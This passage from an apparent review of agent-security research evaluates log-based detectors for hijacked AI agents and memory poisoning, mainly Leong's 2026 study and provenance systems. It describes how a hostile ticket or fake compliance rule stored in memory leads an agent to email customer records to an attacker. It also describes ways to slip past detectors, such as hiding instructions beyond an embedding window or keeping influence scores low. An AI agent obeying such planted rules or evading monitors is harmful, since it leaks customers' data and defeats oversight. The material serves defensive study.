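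The 34% figure is far better than most in the table, but it measures how useful the alerts were to the security team, not how often an alert meant that someone had hijacked an agent. The most common real problem was exposed credentials, such as a password appearing in a session, which happens fairly often and doesn't require an attacker. Other kinds of attack were extremely rare.

Most false alarms came from long, complicated sessions, such as analysing a large body of code. Benchmarks built from short, scripted tasks contain few such sessions, so they may underestimate the false-positive rate for agents that do open-ended work. Recall can't be calculated from the analysts' verdicts, because nobody reviewed the sessions that the system did not flag.

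### Missing labels and adaptive attackers

Most of the high scores come from detectors trained on labelled attacks, and few operators will have many of those. Zavrak tested one type of neural network on RAS-Eval, varying the share of the labels it was trained on. The AUROC was 0.94 with all the labels, 0.80 with 10% of them and 0.58 with 1%.

Zavrak also tried training the network on normal sessions first and adding the labels afterwards, but this did not help. With 5% of the labels, the AUROC was 0.56, compared with 0.71 for a network that skipped the first stage. The result is discouraging for learning mainly from normal behaviour, although Zavrak tested only one way of doing it. *TraceAegis* achieved good results from normal sessions alone, but on two agents with largely fixed workflows.

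Decoys could supply labels during live use, as they did for AgentShield's second detector, but only for attacks that trigger them.

Real attackers can also change their methods when an attack fails. Only one of the eleven studies in the review tests its detector, Praetor, against attackers who adapt. The others use fixed attacks. This is a serious gap, because some of the detectors have weaknesses that an attacker could easily exploit. Zavrak's embeddings, for example, cover only the first 512 characters of each text. If an attacker put the hidden instruction in a ticket after a long complaint about a parcel, the embedding would not include it. The detector could then respond only to what the agent did next.

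An operator can fill part of this gap with a trial. The retailer could run a detector for a week without acting on its alarms, and have staff check a sample of them. That would cover 70,000 sessions of real work, enough to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within about a quarter of its value. Meanwhile, testers could try to hijack a copy of the agent, see which attempts set off alarms, and adjust their tickets until an attempt succeeds without setting one off. The retailer would learn more about the detector's recall from the number of attempts this takes than from another test on a fixed set of attacks.

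## What logs can show about poisoned memory

Testers who try to hijack a copy of the support agent would also have to cover attacks that span several sessions. In memory poisoning, for example, the log of the theft may contain no hostile ticket. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, looked for a trace that such a theft must leave even in a bare list of tool calls. Every theft that met the study's conditions left the trace, but so many harmless sessions also left it that Leong rejected it as a standalone detector.

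### A theft that needs a memory lookup

In Leong's test attack, an agent reads a document that looks like a compliance policy and stores the document's rule about where to send emails. In a later session, a routine task leads the agent to follow the rule and send data to the attacker. The agent's memory has one tool that lists the names of stored facts and another that returns a fact's content. The attacker's address is in the content, so the agent must call the second tool before it can send the email.

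This reasoning holds only if the agent has to use a logged tool to reach its memory. Some frameworks search the memory themselves and add the results to the model's prompt, so the address reaches the model without a tool call.

Suppose the retailer gives its support agent a memory, and a hostile ticket gets the agent to store a rule to copy customer records to an outside address. Weeks later, a different customer complains about a late parcel. The log of tool calls depends on how the rule reaches the model:

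| Event | Log with a memory tool | Log with silent insertion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the complaint | Ticket | Ticket |
| The stored rule reaches the model | Memory lookup | No entry |
| The agent gets the customer's record | Customer lookup | Customer lookup |
| The agent sends the record to the outside address | Email | Email |

With silent insertion, the tool calls are the same as in an ordinary session, but a log that keeps the full text of each model request would still contain the inserted rule.

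Leong compared the two designs using GPT-4.1. With a memory tool, the attack succeeded in 39 of 60 runs, and a detector trained on tool-call patterns flagged all 39. With silent insertion, the attack succeeded in 57 of 60 runs, and the detector flagged none. The two designs also used different software and tool lists, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled. In another silent attack, the same detector did flag sessions, but because of unrelated features such as their length.

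### How the claim changed between versions

Leong trained the detector on 2,520 runs with nine open models and seven set-ups, six of which included a defence. The theft succeeded in 1,919 runs and failed in 601. A one-line rule that flagged any session with a memory lookup before an email caught 98% of the thefts and wrongly flagged 7% of the failed attempts. A random forest with 19 features reached an AUROC of 0.990.

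The failed thefts were a poor substitute for normal work, because the attacker had targeted those agents too. The runs were also very similar. Across all 2,520 runs, the 19 features took only 22 different combinations of values, and a simple table of those combinations scored as well as the random forest. When Leong tested the detector on combinations missing from its training data, its accuracy fell to 76%, the same as labelling every session an attack.

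The first version of the paper measured false alarms only on failed thefts. The second added ordinary sessions, with poor results, but its abstract still called real-time blocking feasible. It also claimed that investigators could distinguish memory poisoning from prompt injection using tool calls alone. The latest version withdraws that claim and says the trace should not be used as a detector on its own. It also withdraws a test on 405 thefts and 560 other sessions with newer models, because the figures could not be reproduced from the released files.

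### Why 289 clean results don't settle the rate

The narrower claim, that a lookup must come before the theft, has held up better. Leong tested it on 289 successful thefts in which the attacker's address was available only through a logged memory tool, and a lookup came first in every one. The thefts came from eight groups of runs that covered four language models, two kinds of memory lookup, and theft by email or by document sharing.

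This result follows partly from the test design, since an agent can't write to an address it doesn't have. The runs mainly confirm that the agents didn't get the address some other way. In the two document-sharing groups, where 112 of the thefts occurred, the prompt also included an instruction for the agent to check its memory.

The 289 thefts came from only 87 configurations (combinations of details such as the task, its wording and the attacker's address). Leong used settings that minimise randomness in the model's output, so ten repeats of a configuration often produce nearly identical sessions, which together can provide little more evidence than one.

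Leong's target was to show, for each group separately, that at most 10% of such thefts could lack the lookup. The groups had between 7 and 33 configurations each, which is too few. Suppose the true rate were 24%. Eleven independent configurations would then all come out clean with a probability of 0.76¹¹, or about 5%, so eleven clean results can't confidently rule out a rate that high. In general, the highest rate that leaves a 5% chance of *n* clean results is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Leong uses a slightly stricter formula, the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval:

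upper limit = 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

This gives 35% for 7 configurations, 24% for 12 and 10.4% for 33. A group would need 35 clean configurations to get below 10%, and none had that many.

Combining the two document-sharing groups gives exactly 35 distinct configurations and a limit of 9.9%. Leong reports this figure but doesn't count the target as met, because the plan called for separate tests and the idea of combining them came after the results. Combining all 87 configurations would lower the limit to about 4%, but that would be an average over very different set-ups, and one model could still break the rule much more often than the others.

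### The same trace in harmless sessions

Agents also have legitimate reasons to check memory before sending an email. If the support agent looks up a customer's preferred contact address and then sends an email there, the log shows the same sequence of actions as in the theft.

Leong tested this in 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models. The memory held only legitimate facts, such as meeting times and project deadlines, and the agent had to email a status update to its team. The detector flagged 24.7% of sessions when using the memory was optional and 57.6% when it was mandatory. It flagged every session in which the agent looked something up in memory before sending an email, and no others.

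These averages may be too favourable for an agent with many stored facts, because a quarter of the sessions started with an empty memory and raised no alarms, and one model never sent an email. The detector flagged about 55% of the sessions with at least one stored fact.

At 1% prevalence and the lower false-positive rate, the positive predictive value is 3.85%. If 100 of the retailer's 10,000 sessions in a day were compromised, there would be about 98 real alarms and 2,445 false ones.

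The false-positive rate also depended on the model and the kind of memory tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models often checked their memory first, which led to rates of 76% to 100%. GPT-4.1 had a rate of zero when it had to request facts by name, but when Leong gave it a search tool instead, it searched before emailing in 33 of 40 harmless sessions. An operator who measures a low false-positive rate would therefore have to measure it again after changing the memory tool.

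In this attack, the theft can't succeed without the memory lookup, but the lookup is a sign of malice only to the extent that it is more common in compromised sessions than in harmless ones. With 98% recall, an alarm multiplies the odds that a session is compromised by about four if the false-positive rate is 24.7%, and by 1.7 if it is 57.6%. If an agent always checks its memory before emailing, finding that sequence in the trace doesn't help determine whether the session is compromised.

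The trace can also appear when an attack fails. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each retrieved the poisoned rule in all 20 of its runs but never sent anything to the attacker.

Leong had suggested narrowing the alarms by checking whether the email went outside the organisation. This check raised no false alarms in the first set of harmless sessions, but only because every email in them went to colleagues. Leong then ran 200 harmless tasks that required an email to a client, supplier or auditor. The agents completed 129 of them, and the check flagged all 129 because each included an outside email. Requiring both an outside recipient and an earlier memory lookup still flagged 58 of the 129, or 45%.

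The check would be useless to the retailer because nearly all its customers have outside addresses. Comparing the recipient's address with the one in the customer's record is more precise, but Leong didn't test that.

### What the trace offers an investigator

The absence of a memory lookup from the log can help an investigator who already suspects a session. If the agent can reach its memory only through a logged tool, and the log shows no lookup before it emailed an outside address, the address came from somewhere else. The investigator can then search the ticket and other inputs from that session. If the framework sometimes inserts memory without logging a lookup, she must also check the full text of the requests sent to the model.

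A lookup that did happen is less informative, because the agent may have retrieved something irrelevant. Leong examined 40 successful thefts in which the hostile rule was already in the prompt. In 12 of them, the agent had also looked up unrelated facts before sending the email. An investigator who saw only the tool names could easily have blamed the memory for those thefts.

An investigator therefore needs the text that each lookup returned. In one experiment, Leong put the hostile rule in the prompt but not in the memory. The agent still looked up facts in 15 of 108 runs. Ten of those runs returned only harmless facts, and four returned nothing because the agent had asked for facts that didn't exist. In the remaining run, the agent copied the rule from the prompt into its memory, then looked it up and retrieved the attacker's address. An investigator who read only that lookup would have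 found the hostile rule but missed that it came from the prompt.

The order of tool calls can also mislead. A model may request a memory lookup and an email in a single response, so the log may list the lookup first even though the model wrote the email before seeing the lookup's result. In a repeat of the experiment with GPT-4.1, 140 of 324 sessions had too few model responses for each tool call to have come from a separate one, and the records don't show which calls came together. Storing a response number with each tool call would show this.

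### Following a poisoned entry to its source

Once an investigator has found the hostile rule in a lookup, she needs to know how it got into the memory. Leong's early logs recorded that an agent had saved something but not what it saved. Leong then added the saved text to the logs and examined 37 thefts in which the agent had written to its memory before sending the email. In all 37, the agent had saved the attacker's rule, which shows that an agent can plant a new copy of the rule during the theft.

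Saving to memory before sending an email is no better a warning sign than looking something up in memory. Leong found such saves in 22 of the 33 harmless sessions he checked. Neither a save nor a lookup appeared in the logs of 53 thefts where the software handled memory without tool calls.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' actions to their evidence, recommends recording the origin of each memory entry when the agent writes it. Without that record, a later check can examine only what the entry says, not what it was based on. Many of the survey's recommended fields would help the retailer:

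| Field | Possible record for the hostile rule |
|---|---|
| Source type | Text returned by the ticket tool |
| Supporting evidence | Ticket number and a hash of its text |
| Time and authoring agent | Date, session identifier, support agent |
| Transformation | The model summarised the ticket as a general rule |
| Update history | Merged with another delivery rule nine days later |

The transformation field matters because the stored text may not match the ticket. If the attacker wrote three paragraphs about an audit and the agent condensed them into one sentence, a search for that sentence would not find the ticket. The survey also recommends labelling entries as raw observations, extracted facts, inferences or revisions. An investigator could then see that the rule was the model's summary of a stranger's message rather than a company policy.

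*MemLineage* (2026), by Ouyang and Hou, describes a memory system that keeps such a history. It adds a hash of every new entry to an append-only log, arranged as a tree so that outsiders can check single entries. If the operator deletes an entry, the system adds a marker with the entry's identifier and the reason for the deletion, and the original hash remains. The hash proves that the entry existed, but the operator needs snapshots of the memory to recover its text.

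The system also links each new entry to the earlier ones that were in the model's context when the agent wrote it. One version uses a second language model to score how strongly each earlier entry influenced the new one, and ignores scores below a threshold. An attacker who keeps the score low enough could break the chain of links. Also keeping a full list of the entries that were in context would be safer for an investigation, even though many will be irrelevant.

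Leong points out that signatures on memory entries can't expose a rule that the agent saved through its normal, authorised route. The links also only connect memory entries to each other, so tracing the first hostile entry to the ticket still requires the log of the earlier session. An operator who keeps logs for only a sample of sessions may not have that log.

Finding the first entry doesn't show how far the rule has spread. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, compares snapshots of the memory taken before and after the attacker's text arrives to identify the original poisoned entries. It separately measures how long those entries last and whether their content spreads to other entries. Once the content has spread, deleting the original is not enough, and the operator has to follow the links forward to every entry derived from it.

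The investigator also has to find out which sessions the rule affected, but a record of retrievals shows only which sessions received it. Leong tested an attack that hides the attacker's address in a record of past work, which the software retrieves and inserts silently. The poisoned record reached the model in all 360 runs. The agent sent or drafted an email to an outside address in all 60 runs that involved following up on a meeting, but in none of the 60 that involved writing a compliance report. To learn which customers' data left the company, the retailer would have to check the outgoing emails in every session that received the rule.
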